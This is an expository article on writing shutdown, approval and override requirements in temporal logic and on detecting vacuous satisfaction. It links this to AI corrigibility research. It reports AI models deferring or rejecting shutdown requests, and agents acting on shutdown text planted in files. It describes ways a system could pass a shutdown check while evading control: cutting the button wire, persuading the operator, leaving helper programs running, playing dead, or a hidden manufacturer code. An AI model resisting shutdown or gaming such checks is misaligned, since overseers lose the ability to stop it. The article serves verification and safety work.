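# Shutdown and human-override requirements in temporal logic: trivial satisfaction and how to check for it

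## Temporal logic, reactive systems and satisfaction for the wrong reason

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and engineers now also use it to specify circuits, protocols and controllers. A shutdown requirement such as "whenever the operator requests a shutdown, the system eventually turns off" can be written as a short LTL formula, and software can then prove or disprove that a model of the system satisfies it.

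Such a proof can establish very little, because a system that is off from the start satisfies the formula, and so does a system that never receives a request. Both are degenerate systems, meaning that they satisfy the specification (the formula or formulas a system has to meet) but fail to serve its purpose.

### Traces and temporal operators

Shutdown requirements concern reactive systems, which interact with their environment continuously. *Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2018) gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical cases. To describe a reactive system, we start with a list of facts, each true or false at each step. The environment, which includes the human operator, sets some of these facts, called inputs, and the system sets the rest, called outputs. A small example has one input, req (the operator is requesting a shutdown), and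 two outputs, work (the system is doing its job) and off (the system is off).

A trace records one run as the sequence of facts true at each step:

{work}, {work, req}, {work}, {off}, {off}, {off}, …

With steps numbered from 0, the operator makes a request at step 1, the system keeps working at step 2, and it is off from step 3 onward. Traces are infinite even when the system stops. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) represent a terminating run by repeating its final state forever, so a shutdown appears as an infinite sequence of off states.

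LTL formulas combine these facts with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators:

| Formula | Holds at the current step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | X off: the system is off at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | F off: the system turns off sooner or later |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬(work ∧ off): the system never works while off |
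| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | work U req: a request comes, and the system works until then |
| p W q | p U q holds, or p holds for ever | ¬off W req: the system does not turn off before a request, and perhaps no request comes |

X and U are enough to define the others. F p abbreviates true U p, G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p, and p W q abbreviates (p U q) ∨ G p. Many authors, including Finkbeiner and Klein, write a box for G, a diamond for F and a circle for X. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

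The shutdown sentence is G(req → F off). The trace above satisfies it because off at step 3 follows the request at step 1. The trace violates the stricter G(req → X off) because the system is still working at step 2. The choice between U and W also matters because req is an input. The formula ¬off U req holds only if the operator eventually makes a request, which the system should not guarantee. The formula ¬off W req forbids shutdown before a request but does not require the operator to make one.

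### Moore machines

Formulas describe traces, which a Moore machine can produce. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state and whose next state depends on the current state and the input. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the usual definition: a finite set of states with an initial state q₀, a function δ that maps a state and an input to the next state, and a function, denoted here by out, that maps each state to its outputs. On inputs I₀, I₁, I₂, …, the machine passes through the states qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, Iᵢ) and produces out(q₀), out(q₁), out(q₂), and so on.

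A shutdown controller needs two states, On and Off. It outputs work in On and off in Off. The machine starts in On, moves to Off when req is true, and stays there permanently. If the operator makes a request at step 1, the trace is {work}, {work, req}, {off}, {off}, … The output is always off one step after a request, so this machine satisfies G(req → X off).

The delay affects how one has to write the requirement. The formula G(req → off) demands a shutdown in the same step as the request. A Moore machine fixes its output for each step before that step's input can have any effect, and the operator may make a request at any step. The only Moore machines that satisfy the formula are therefore off at every step, and so useless, even though the formula looks only slightly stricter than a sensible requirement.

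A Mealy machine, whose output may depend on the current input as well as the state, has no such difficulty. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives the example G(r ↔ g), where r is an input and g an output. A Mealy machine can copy r into g, while a Moore machine would have to match g to r before receiving r. A Mealy machine can achieve whatever a Moore machine can, but *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) notes that the converse fails. The Moore convention is more cautious for shutdown, since a real controller needs time to react to a signal.

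### Safety, liveness and the missing "there exists"

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite runs and distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the finite stretch up to that point a bad prefix. G(req → X off) is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as the system is not off in the step after a request. With a liveness property, every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. G(req → F off) is a liveness property, of the type that Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service.

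If an operator requested a shutdown a year ago and the system is still running, the system has not yet violated G(req → F off), because it may turn off tomorrow. No finite log can prove a violation. The formula G(req → (off ∨ X off ∨ X X off)) sets a deadline of two steps after the request, so three consecutive log entries can prove a violation.

A system that does nothing satisfies prohibitions such as G ¬(work ∧ off). The software newsletter Computer Things says that it satisfies all safety properties, but deadlines are safety properties too, and a running system that does nothing when a request arrives violates the two-step formula. A system that was off from the start satisfies that formula trivially, so it is the degenerate case to check for.

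Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses the smallest safety property that contains the original and a liveness property that excludes exactly the runs this adds. For example, p U q ("p until q") is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. The safety part, p W q, forbids p from becoming false before q holds, and the liveness part, F q, requires q to hold eventually.

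A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its traces does. The system therefore still satisfies the formula after some of its traces are removed, so no LTL formula can require that a behaviour be possible. For example, F req means that the operator eventually makes a request in every run, not that the operator *can* make one. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express that certain runs exist, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out, although they too consider only one path at a time and cannot compare two.

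### Three questions about one formula

Model checking determines whether every trace of a machine satisfies a formula. In the method Finkbeiner and Klein describe, the tool translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, combines this automaton with the machine, and searches for a run that both permit. If there is one, the tool returns it as a counterexample.

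Realizability depends only on the formula and the division of its variables into inputs and outputs. A specification is realizable if some machine satisfies it whatever inputs the environment chooses, and synthesis means constructing such a machine. Tools usually decide realizability by solving a game between the environment and the system.

Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that the formula be true of at least one trace. G(req ↔ off) is satisfiable, since it is true of a trace in which neither req nor off ever holds, but no Moore machine realizes it. Finkbeiner and Klein report that checking a given machine against an LTL formula can be done in space polynomial in the size of the formula, while synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair to synthesis, because some short formulas have only enormous machines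 as solutions, and in model checking the machine is already given.

If the answer to any of the three questions is positive, we still don't know which machine we have. Finkbeiner and Klein specify an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. It must never grant access to both at once and must eventually grant every request. They show two machines that comply. One grants access only when a request is open. The other always grants access to one of the clients, even if neither has asked, and switches when the other client makes a request.

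With shutdown, compliant machines differ more widely. The two-state controller realizes G(req → X off), and so does a one-state machine whose output is always off. Finkbeiner and Klein describe bounded synthesis, a method that can find a machine with the fewest possible states. For this formula, it would return the one-state machine, which never runs.

### An implication whose condition never occurs

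The standard example of satisfaction for the wrong reason is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", or G(req → F grant). The implication p → q means ¬p ∨ q, so it is true wherever p is false. If no request ever occurs in a system, req is false at every step, so the implication is true at every step and the whole formula holds, regardless of grants. The same system also satisfies G(req → F(grant ∧ ¬grant)), which requires every request to be eventually followed by a contradiction.

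*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) uses this example to introduce vacuous satisfaction, in which some part of the formula plays no role. The formal test replaces that part and checks whether the formula still holds. Armoni and colleagues observe that model checkers give a counterexample when a formula fails, but most give no witness when it holds. An engineer who sees "satisfied" therefore has nothing to inspect. The problem is common enough in practice that a verification group at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, quoted in the paper, considered it serious. In that group's experience, vacuous passes always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

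Requests come from the environment, and a Moore machine on its own has a transition for every input, so some of its traces always contain requests. A model can exclude requests only if it also covers the environment. The modeller may have left the request signal unconnected, written an assumption about the operator that rules requests out, or modelled a system that can stop the operator from making one. The first two are mistakes in the model. The third is the behaviour that a shutdown requirement exists to prevent, yet G(req → F off) still holds because no request occurs.

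Software for AI agents has the same weakness. *Bounded Loops* (2026) discusses agent harnesses, the programs that run an AI model in a loop and check its work, mostly with hand-written commands and test suites. The paper notes that vacuity detection is largely automatic for temporal formulas, but finds no equivalent tool for harnesses.

### What people want from a system they can shut down

The literature on AI safety asks for more than a response to a request. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts by its creators to correct it, and they study a shutdown button as the smallest instance of the problem. Their agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes. They list five conditions:

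1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. U must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximize its normal utility function.

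A calculation with invented numbers shows how the second and third conditions conflict. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown after a press is worth c. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but either change reduces the value of normal operation by 1.

With c = 4, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. With c = 20, leaving it alone is worth 15, and causing the press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. With c = 10, leaving it alone is worth more than either kind of interference. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both failures and propose an equalizing value like this for their simplest model, but they knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

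*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the list to three conditions: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. The third condition is included because, if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may build useful ones that do not.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, changes this by replacing the button with any kind of shutdown request and limiting the first two conditions to specified circumstances C. He also drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

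Thornley's first condition is a property of a single trace. In temporal logic it becomes G(req → F off), or a version with a deadline. Thorstad restricts the condition to circumstances C. If c stands for "the circumstances obtain", the formula becomes G((c ∧ req) → F off), which is still a property of a single trace. The restriction adds a second way to satisfy the requirement vacuously, since c may never be true in the model.

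Thornley defines preventing and causing a button press by comparing probabilities, as the agent estimates them. Let g be the probability of a press if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent prevents a press by acting so that the probability is lower than g, and causes one by acting so that it is higher. A single trace doesn't show these probabilities. The trace {work}, {work}, {work}, … may come from a good system with a contented operator, or from a system that has talked the operator out of pressing the button.

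Telling these apart requires knowing what the operator would have done if the system had behaved differently, which takes at least a second trace. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) treat requirements that involve more than one trace as hyperproperties, which are properties of sets of traces. Their main example is noninterference, a rule from computer security: users with low clearance must observe the same things they would if users with high clearance had entered no inputs. "The system does not influence the request" has a similar form, with the system's actions in place of the high-clearance inputs and the request in place of the low-clearance observations.

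Part of the ban can be written in LTL. If the model has an output `cut` for cutting the button's wire, `G ¬cut` is an ordinary safety property, but it covers only the acts that someone listed. Soares and colleagues raise a related objection to penalties for deception, which would leave the agent with a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Their own conditions are even harder to write as a trace formula because they concern incentives. An agent with a bad incentive and no opportunity to act on it may produce the same traces as an agent without the incentive.

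"Otherwise pursue goals competently" can only partly be expressed as a property of single traces. For a fixed task one can write F req ∨ G F done, where done marks a completed job. The formula holds if a request comes at some point or the system goes on completing jobs for ever. It rules out the machine that is always off, since that machine completes nothing in a run without requests. Judging how well the system performs relative to what it could have done again requires a comparison between runs. A system that provokes a request on its first day also satisfies the formula, without finishing any job. Thornley's second condition excludes that system, but Thorstad's version does so only if "competently" means more than this formula expresses.

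## Writing a shutdown, approval or override requirement, and the useless systems that meet it

A person can keep control of a machine by telling it to stop, by withholding permission for an action, or by taking over the controls. A short formula can express each of these:

| Requirement | First draft | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown: whenever the operator requests a shutdown, the system eventually turns off | G(req → F off) | req | off |
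| Approval: the system acts only when it has approval | G(act → ok) | ok | act |
| Override: when the operator overrides the system, it is in manual mode at the next step | G(ovr → X manual) | ovr | manual |

Very similar formulas appear in work on AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents built on language models, gives G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data without authentication. ¬auth → ¬access is equivalent to access → auth, which is the form of the approval draft. The survey also gives G(tool_call → X verify_output), which requires a check right after every tool call. This resembles the override draft, but the agent decides whether to call a tool, so it can satisfy the formula by never calling one. It can't avoid an override this way, because the human sets ovr.

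The approval draft has the same timing problem as G(req → off). It compares an output with an input at the same step, so a Moore machine can satisfy it only by never acting. For a Moore machine, the approval has to come one step earlier, as in ¬act ∧ G(X act → ok). This formula forbids action at step 0 and afterwards allows an action only if approval held at the step before.

### Machines that satisfy the drafts

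The always-off machine has one state, in which its outputs are off, and it stays there on every input. If the operator requests a shutdown at step 5, the shutdown draft requires the outputs to be off at step 5 or some later step, and they are already off at step 5. The same holds for a request at any other step, so the machine satisfies the draft whatever the operator does.

A machine that is always in manual mode satisfies the override draft for much the same reason. If ovr is true at step 5, manual is true at step 6, because it is true at every step. The operator has to do by hand all the work the machine should have done.

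The machine that never acts satisfies the approval draft, G(act → ok), differently. Since act is false at every step, act → ok is always true, with or without approval. The machine would also satisfy G(act → (ok ∧ ¬ok)), which permits an action only when ok is both true and false. The always-off machine fails the corresponding test, G(req → F(off ∧ ¬off)), but it satisfies G off, which doesn't mention the request. Vacuity checks automate substitutions of this kind.

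A degenerate machine can also do some work. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe an arbiter that eventually grants every request only because it serves its two clients in turn forever, without reading their requests. A shutdown controller can likewise alternate {work}, {off}, {work}, {off}, …, working half the time and ignoring the operator. If a request comes while it is working, it is off at the next step. If a request comes while it is off, the draft requirement is already satisfied.

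Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that this kind of mistake is harder to find than a requirement that is too strict. A synthesis tool reports when no machine can meet a specification, but when the specification is too loose, the tool returns a machine without indicating which decisions it made by itself. They call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it also matches the user's intent, and add that completeness cannot be defined formally because it depends on that intent.

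For the arbiter, they suggest replacing the implication with an equivalence. For shutdown, that would give G(req ↔ F off), which is far too strong. If the system turns off at step 3, F off is also true at steps 0, 1 and 2, so the operator must have been requesting a shutdown since step 0. If the first request comes at step 3, the formula is false whatever the system does, because the lack of a request at step 0 means the system must never turn off, but the request at step 3 means it must eventually do so.

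The next machine does respond to requests. It has two states, On and Off, and moves to Off when req is true and to On when req is false:

{work}, {work, req}, {off}, {work}, {work}, …

The request at step 1 requires off at some step from 1 onward, and off is true at step 2. The machine even satisfies the strict version G(req → X off), because its off output copies req one step later. If a step lasts ten milliseconds, an operator who presses the button once may not notice any interruption. The override draft likewise allows the system to hand over the controls for one step and then take them back.

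F sets no time limit, so a machine can also satisfy the draft by waiting. For example, it could start a counter at the request and turn off a million steps later. But a Moore machine with n states that satisfies the draft must turn off within n steps of the request. If it stayed on for n + 1 steps, starting with the request, it would be in some state twice. An environment that kept repeating the inputs between those two visits could then keep it on forever, which would violate the draft.

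This limit can still be too long to be useful, because it grows with the size of the machine. A 64-bit counter with a step of one millisecond allows a delay of more than 500 million years. A program with unlimited memory needn't have any limit. After each request, it could keep running for as long as it had already run, and only then stop.

Experimenters may be much stricter about delay. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and lets a language model terminate, defer, reject the request or check its signature. It counts a deferral as non-compliance. In one example, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine and then deferred; its stated reason was that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". If it had submitted its work and then stopped, the run would have satisfied G(req → F off).

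In the tests based on recorded sessions with software developers, 70.5% of the non-compliant responses were explicit deferrals or rejections. The scoring is based only on how the model answers the request, so it doesn't show how many of the deferring models would have met a requirement that uses F by stopping later.

### Requests and runs missing from the model

A controller with one state that always outputs work and never turns off fails the draft shutdown requirement on its own, because it keeps working after a request at step 1. But if someone connects it to an environment model in which req was mistakenly left set to false, the only remaining trace is {work}, {work}, {work}, …. This trace contains no request, so the controller passes even though it cannot shut down.

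The model here is wrong if the real operator has a working button. If the wire in the real device is loose or the system has cut it, the model is accurate, but the device is still dangerous.

A model can also lose runs when its constraints contradict each other. A Moore machine always has a next state, but many model checkers let the user describe the permitted steps with constraints. The tutorial for the model checker NuSMV warns that contradictory constraints produce a deadlock, a state with no successor, which can make some specifications vacuously true and the description impossible to implement.

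Four plausible lines are enough to cause this in a shutdown model:

- At the start, work is true and off is false.
- Work and off are never true together.
- If work is true, it is true at the next step, because nothing may interrupt the job.
- If req is true, off is true at the next step.

The model can continue as long as no request comes. When the operator makes a request, the next state has to contain both work and off, which the second line forbids, so the run stops. LTL formulas apply to infinite runs, and the only infinite run of this model is {work}, {work}, {work}, …, which contains no request. So the shutdown draft holds, and so does G ¬req, although the operator can make a request at any step.

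If the modeller adds a fifth line that makes the run start with a request, perhaps to test that case, no infinite runs are left. Every statement about all runs is then true, so the model satisfies G(req → F off), G(req → G ¬off) and any contradiction.

This mistake is easy to make when modelling shutdown, because people naturally think of shutdown as the end of the program. A modeller who gives the off state no successor removes every run in which the system shuts down. The remaining runs satisfy G ¬off, so the model checker would confirm that the system never turns off. The modeller can fix this by giving the off state a transition to itself, which follows the convention of repeating a terminating run's last state forever.

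### A system that is off in name only

Suppose the controller has started a helper program, and suppose we add an output, child, that is true while this program runs:

{work, child}, {work, child, req}, {off, child}, {off, child}, …

The shutdown draft doesn't mention child, so the trace satisfies it. The trace would also satisfy a one-step deadline and a rule that the system must stay off. An author who knows about the helper program can include it in the requirement, for instance as G(req → F(off ∧ ¬child)), but this formula still doesn't cover programs that nobody thought of.

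Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists what can outlast an AI agent when someone stops it. The agent may have launched programs, delegated work to other agents or scheduled tasks for later. Saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations may also affect other programs after the run has ended. Stopping the agent may even start new activity. In Lu's example, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops, so *off* becoming true triggers the task.

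Lu's remedy is an architecture for evaluation environments. The environment records everything an agent starts or delegates, and the agents can't alter this record. On shutdown, a controller cancels the related work, disables schedules and revokes access. A separate verifier then checks that no processes, pending tasks or permissions remain. Under this design, being "off" requires far more than ending the agent's process. However, if the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well. It also can't necessarily undo changes that the agent has already made in another organisation's systems.

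Researchers define shutdown in quite different ways. Biyani and colleagues count a model as stopped when it returns the terminate action. For the two coding benchmarks, they show the model recorded histories without executing any commands, so there is no running task to end. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest counting a system as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. But a small program that restarts the system later could run below that threshold.

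Goldstein and Robinson also describe how training could make a button press an unreliable sign of shutdown. If developers reward an AI for pressing its shutdown button, it may come to value the pressing itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could press it and keep running. An output named "off" that records button presses would be true even while the AI was running.

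Some researchers limit what they claim for this reason. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They say explicitly that this guarantee covers the system's decisions, not its external effects. They argue that any model of the physical world depends on assumptions that users, and even the modellers, may overlook. For shutdown, a proof of this type would show that the agent decides to turn off when it believes it has been asked to. Engineers would need separate evidence that the decision cuts the power and that real requests reach the agent.

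Inputs can be ambiguous too. The symbol req may stand for "an authorised operator requests a shutdown" or for "the agent reads text that looks like a request". In a variant of their tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues placed a shutdown message in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Gemini therefore usually shut down as required if req includes any text that looks like a request, but it shut down 26 times without a request if req includes only those from an authorised operator. In an approval requirement, ok may mean that a person has considered the particular action, or only that a flag is set.

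### Formula, model or letter

When a proof turns out to be worthless, comparing the model's traces with the real system's runs helps find the fault. If the model permits a plainly unacceptable trace, such as {off}, {off}, {off}, …, the formula is too weak. If the real system has runs that the model lacks, such as runs with requests, the model is wrong. If the traces look right and none are missing, but the real system keeps doing things while off is true, the proposition off doesn't mean what whoever wrote the requirement intended.

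Logic alone can't find a fault of this last kind. If someone replaced off with p17 throughout the formula and the model, the model checker would give the same answer, so the answer can't depend on what off stands for. Adding more letters, such as child, helps with the cases the author has thought of, but each new letter needs a connection to a fact in the world, and somebody has to check that connection by inspecting or testing the device.

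### Deadlines, latches and deadlock checks

Faults in the formula or the model often yield to simple changes in wording. A deadline replaces F off with "off within k steps". A latch, G(off → X off), requires the system to stay off once it is off. A deadlock check looks for states without successors. The table applies them to the degenerate shutdown systems, with a deadline of two steps:

| System or model | Where the fault lies | Deadline | Latch | Deadlock check |
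|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | Formula | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Off at every other step | Formula | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Off for one step after a request | Formula | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Off after a million steps | Formula | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Request line stuck at false | Model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Request leads to a dead end | Model | Missed | Missed | Caught |
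| Off, with a helper program running | Letter | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Adding a deadline turns the shutdown draft into a safety property such as G(req → (off ∨ X off ∨ X X off)), or a longer formula of the same form if the deadline is later. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, because time moves on whatever the system does. Requirements engineers have a stock wording for such rules, the *Bounded Response* pattern, which reads, in essence, "whenever P holds, Q is true within the next k time units". Its example is a machine that must inform the user of a suspected malfunction within 11 time units.

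The drawback is that someone has to choose k. If k is too large, the system can keep running until the deadline and do a good deal of harm without violating the formula. If k is too small, the system may have to stop in a dangerous position. Lu notes that when a service must keep running, the deadline has to leave time for a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. Long deadlines also make long formulas. Thirty seconds at ten milliseconds per step is 3,000 steps, so the formula contains `off` 3,001 times unless the tool offers an abbreviation.

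A bound on the average stopping time does not guarantee that every run stops by a deadline. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) measures one kind of agent by the expected number of steps before it shuts down. A system that stops after one step in 99% of runs and after 10,001 steps in the rest has an average of 101 steps. Gunter et al. acknowledge that their definition lets an agent resist shutdown for a time, provided that it shuts down later.

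The latch, G(off → X off), excludes both the alternating machine and the machine that turns off for a single step, but it can fail on recorded runs because they are finite. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which deals with policies trained from temporal formulas, uses a finite-trace version of the logic because training episodes end at a fixed step. In such logics, X p is normally false at the last step because there is no next one, so any recording that ends with the system off would violate the latch. The formula G(off → G off) has the same meaning on infinite traces and avoids the problem on finite ones.

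A strict latch also means that nobody can turn the system back on. One false alarm, or one mistaken press of the button, puts it out of use for good. The usual way out is another input, restart, with the rule G((off ∧ ¬restart) → X off). This has a gap of its own. Suppose the system is off and the operator sends restart and req at the same step. The request is satisfied already, because off is true now, and the restart signal releases the latch, so the system may start again in spite of the request. To give the request priority, one can write:

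G((off ∧ (req ∨ ¬restart)) → X off)

The new letter also needs a meaning. For Lu, a restart requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the system will reuse. The override draft needs the same kind of latch, with *manual* in place of *off* and a signal for the operator to return control.

The latch restricts only the states labelled off in the model. Gunter and colleagues define shutdown as a set of states that the agent can never leave. They prove that if nearly optimal agents shut down within N steps on average, agents that are somewhat closer to optimal will do so within N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar environment. The exception, which they call playing dead, is when the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. A model in which this state is labelled off but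 has no exit will satisfy the latch.

Existing tools can check for deadlocks. According to *Check for Transition Relation Totality*, NuSMV uses basic model-checking operations to determine whether any state lacks a successor. *nuXmv debugging models* (Magnago, 2020) shows the corresponding command in a related tool, nuXmv, on a model with two rules: if x is 2, the next x must be 0, and if y is a, the next x must be 1. The command reports the state in which x is 2 and y is a, which has no successor because the next x would have to be both 0 and 1.

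Without such a command, one can check whether the model checker proves a contradiction such as G(req ∧ ¬req). If it does, the model has no infinite runs. This cruder test misses the four-line model, which still has one infinite run. The full check detects the problem but doesn't identify which of the contradictory lines is at fault, so the modeller has to spend time finding it. The NuSMV tutorial recommends, where possible, a more restricted style of description that avoids the problem but is less flexible.

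### Agents whose only goal is to shut down

The always-off machine satisfies both a deadline and a latch, and the latch also makes any unnecessary shutdown permanent. Adding ¬off W req, which forbids shutdown before a request, excludes that machine but also rules out turning off early because of a fire or an empty battery. A realizability check determines whether any machine can meet all the conditions together.

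Goldstein and Robinson propose deliberately building AI systems with the same tendency. Shutdown would be the system's only final goal, and its designers would block shutdown until the system had done useful work. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the system learned to break into the safe, it would use this dangerous ability to turn itself off.

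They concede that a highly capable system may overcome the obstacles at once and shut down without doing anything, which may make such systems seem useless. They reply that this failure is harmless and shows the designers that the obstacles were too weak. Gunter and colleagues are less favourable, describing an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but "not very useful". They cite earlier work in which an agent receives negative rewards while it runs and zero once it has shut down. If each step gives a reward of −1, a hundred steps of work total −100, so the agent does best to stop as soon as it can.

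In temporal logic, the obstacles amount to ¬off W (req ∨ done), which means the system doesn't turn off until a person requests it or the task is complete. This excludes the always-off machine, but an agent that wants to shut down can still do so by finishing the task or by provoking a request, which may be quicker. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that its users turn it off. They suggest making shutdown slow in such cases, by reducing the system's computing power until it can barely run, so that it gains less from bad behaviour than from doing the work. The formula would accept both bad behaviour and doing the work, since it requires only that a request or the completion of the task come before shutdown.

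Training an agent to be indifferent to how long it runs can also make it less useful. Thorstad examines a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to make short and long runs equally likely and to collect as many coins as possible in each. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. An agent trained only to collect coins would choose the long run and get 100, while the indifferent agent would get 50.5 on average. The indifferent agent still scores perfectly on the method's measure of usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad observes that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, and that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

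## Checking whether a requirement holds vacuously

A model checker reports that G(req → F off) is satisfied both for a working shutdown controller and for a machine that is always off. A vacuity check can distinguish the two. It changes one part of the formula at a time to make the formula harder to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. If a harder version still holds, the part that changed had no effect on the original result.

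### The procedure

Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, give the standard version for LTL. It starts from a system that satisfies the formula.

1. Rewrite each implication p → q as ¬p ∨ q. For each place where a fact occurs, count the negations above it. An even number gives the occurrence positive polarity, and an odd number gives it negative polarity.
2. Replace one positive occurrence with false, or one negative occurrence with true. Either change makes the formula harder to satisfy.
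3. Model-check the new formula on the same system.
4. If it holds, the occurrence is idle, and the system satisfies the original formula vacuously. If it fails, keep the counterexample.
5. Restore the original formula and repeat for the next occurrence.

The shutdown draft becomes G(¬req ∨ F off). Since req is under one negation, we replace it with true, and the formula simplifies to G F off, which means the system is off infinitely often. Since off is under no negation, we replace it with false. F false can never hold, so this leaves G ¬req, which means no request ever occurs.

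The always-off machine satisfies G F off, so req is idle, meaning the machine would pass even if the formula didn't mention requests. A system that never receives a request satisfies G ¬req, so off is idle, and replacing it with any other fact would give the same result.

The counterexample from step 4 is an interesting witness. It is a trace of the system, so it satisfies the original formula, but it violates the stronger one. The two-state controller, which works until a request and then stays off, has a witness for each fact:

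- for req: {work}, {work}, {work}, …
- for off: {work}, {work, req}, {off}, {off}, …

In the first trace, the system keeps running while nobody asks it to stop, which violates G F off. In the second, the system turns off after a request, which violates G ¬req. These traces are worth reading even when the check finds nothing wrong, because they are examples of the behavior the proof covers.

The same steps work for the override requirement and for the Moore machine version of the approval requirement, in which approval must come one step before the action.

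| Requirement | Replacement | Stronger formula | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F off) | req by true | G F off | A machine that is always off |
| G(req → F off) | off by false | G ¬req | A model without requests |
| G(ovr → X manual) | ovr by true | G X manual | A machine that is always in manual mode |
| G(ovr → X manual) | manual by false | G ¬ovr | A model without overrides |
| ¬act ∧ G(X act → ok) | second act by true | ¬act ∧ G ok | A model whose operator approves at every step |
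| ¬act ∧ G(X act → ok) | ok by false | ¬act ∧ G ¬X act | A machine that never acts |

The fifth row describes a fault in the model of the human. If ok is true at every step, the proof does not show that the machine would wait for approval.

Each occurrence requires one more run of the model checker. Ball and Kupferman note that detecting vacuity in LTL takes polynomial space, so by this measure it is no harder than model checking.

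### Late and brief shutdowns pass

Applied to the degenerate systems from the previous section, the test gives these results:

| System or model | G F off | G ¬req | Vacuity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | Holds | Fails | Caught |
| Off at every other step | Holds | Fails | Caught |
| Request line stuck at false | Fails | Holds | Caught |
| Request leads to a dead end | Fails | Holds | Caught |
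| Off for one step after a request | Fails | Fails | Missed |
| Off after a million steps | Fails | Fails | Missed |
| Off, with a helper program running | Fails | Fails | Missed |

The machine that turns off for a single step passes the vacuity test because it responds to requests. A trace with no request violates G F off, since the machine never turns off, and a trace with a request violates G ¬req. The same two traces show that the machine that waits a million steps also passes. In both machines the request does cause the shutdown, and the fault is that the formula is too weak. The vacuity test is therefore best run on a requirement that already has a latch and a deadline.

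The test also needs only one witness trace for each occurrence, however unusual. Suppose a machine has a second input, code, which only its manufacturer can set. If code is true at step 0, the machine starts work at step 1 and obeys shutdown requests. Otherwise it stays off forever. The trace {off, code}, {work}, {work}, … violates G F off, and a trace with a request violates G ¬req, so the machine passes, even though it behaves like the always-off machine for everyone except the manufacturer.

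*Vacuity in synthesis* (2021) points out that a system can be non-vacuous in the technical sense while other systems that satisfy the same specification show more interesting behaviour, and uses this comparison to choose between controllers during synthesis.

### How the definition changed

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM published the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997 and a longer version in 2001. As Ball and Kupferman summarise, a part of a formula does not affect the result if the system still satisfies the formula after any change to that part. Testing every possible change would require infinitely many checks. Polarity reduces these to one for each occurrence, because a system that satisfies the formula with the hardest replacement also satisfies it with all the others.

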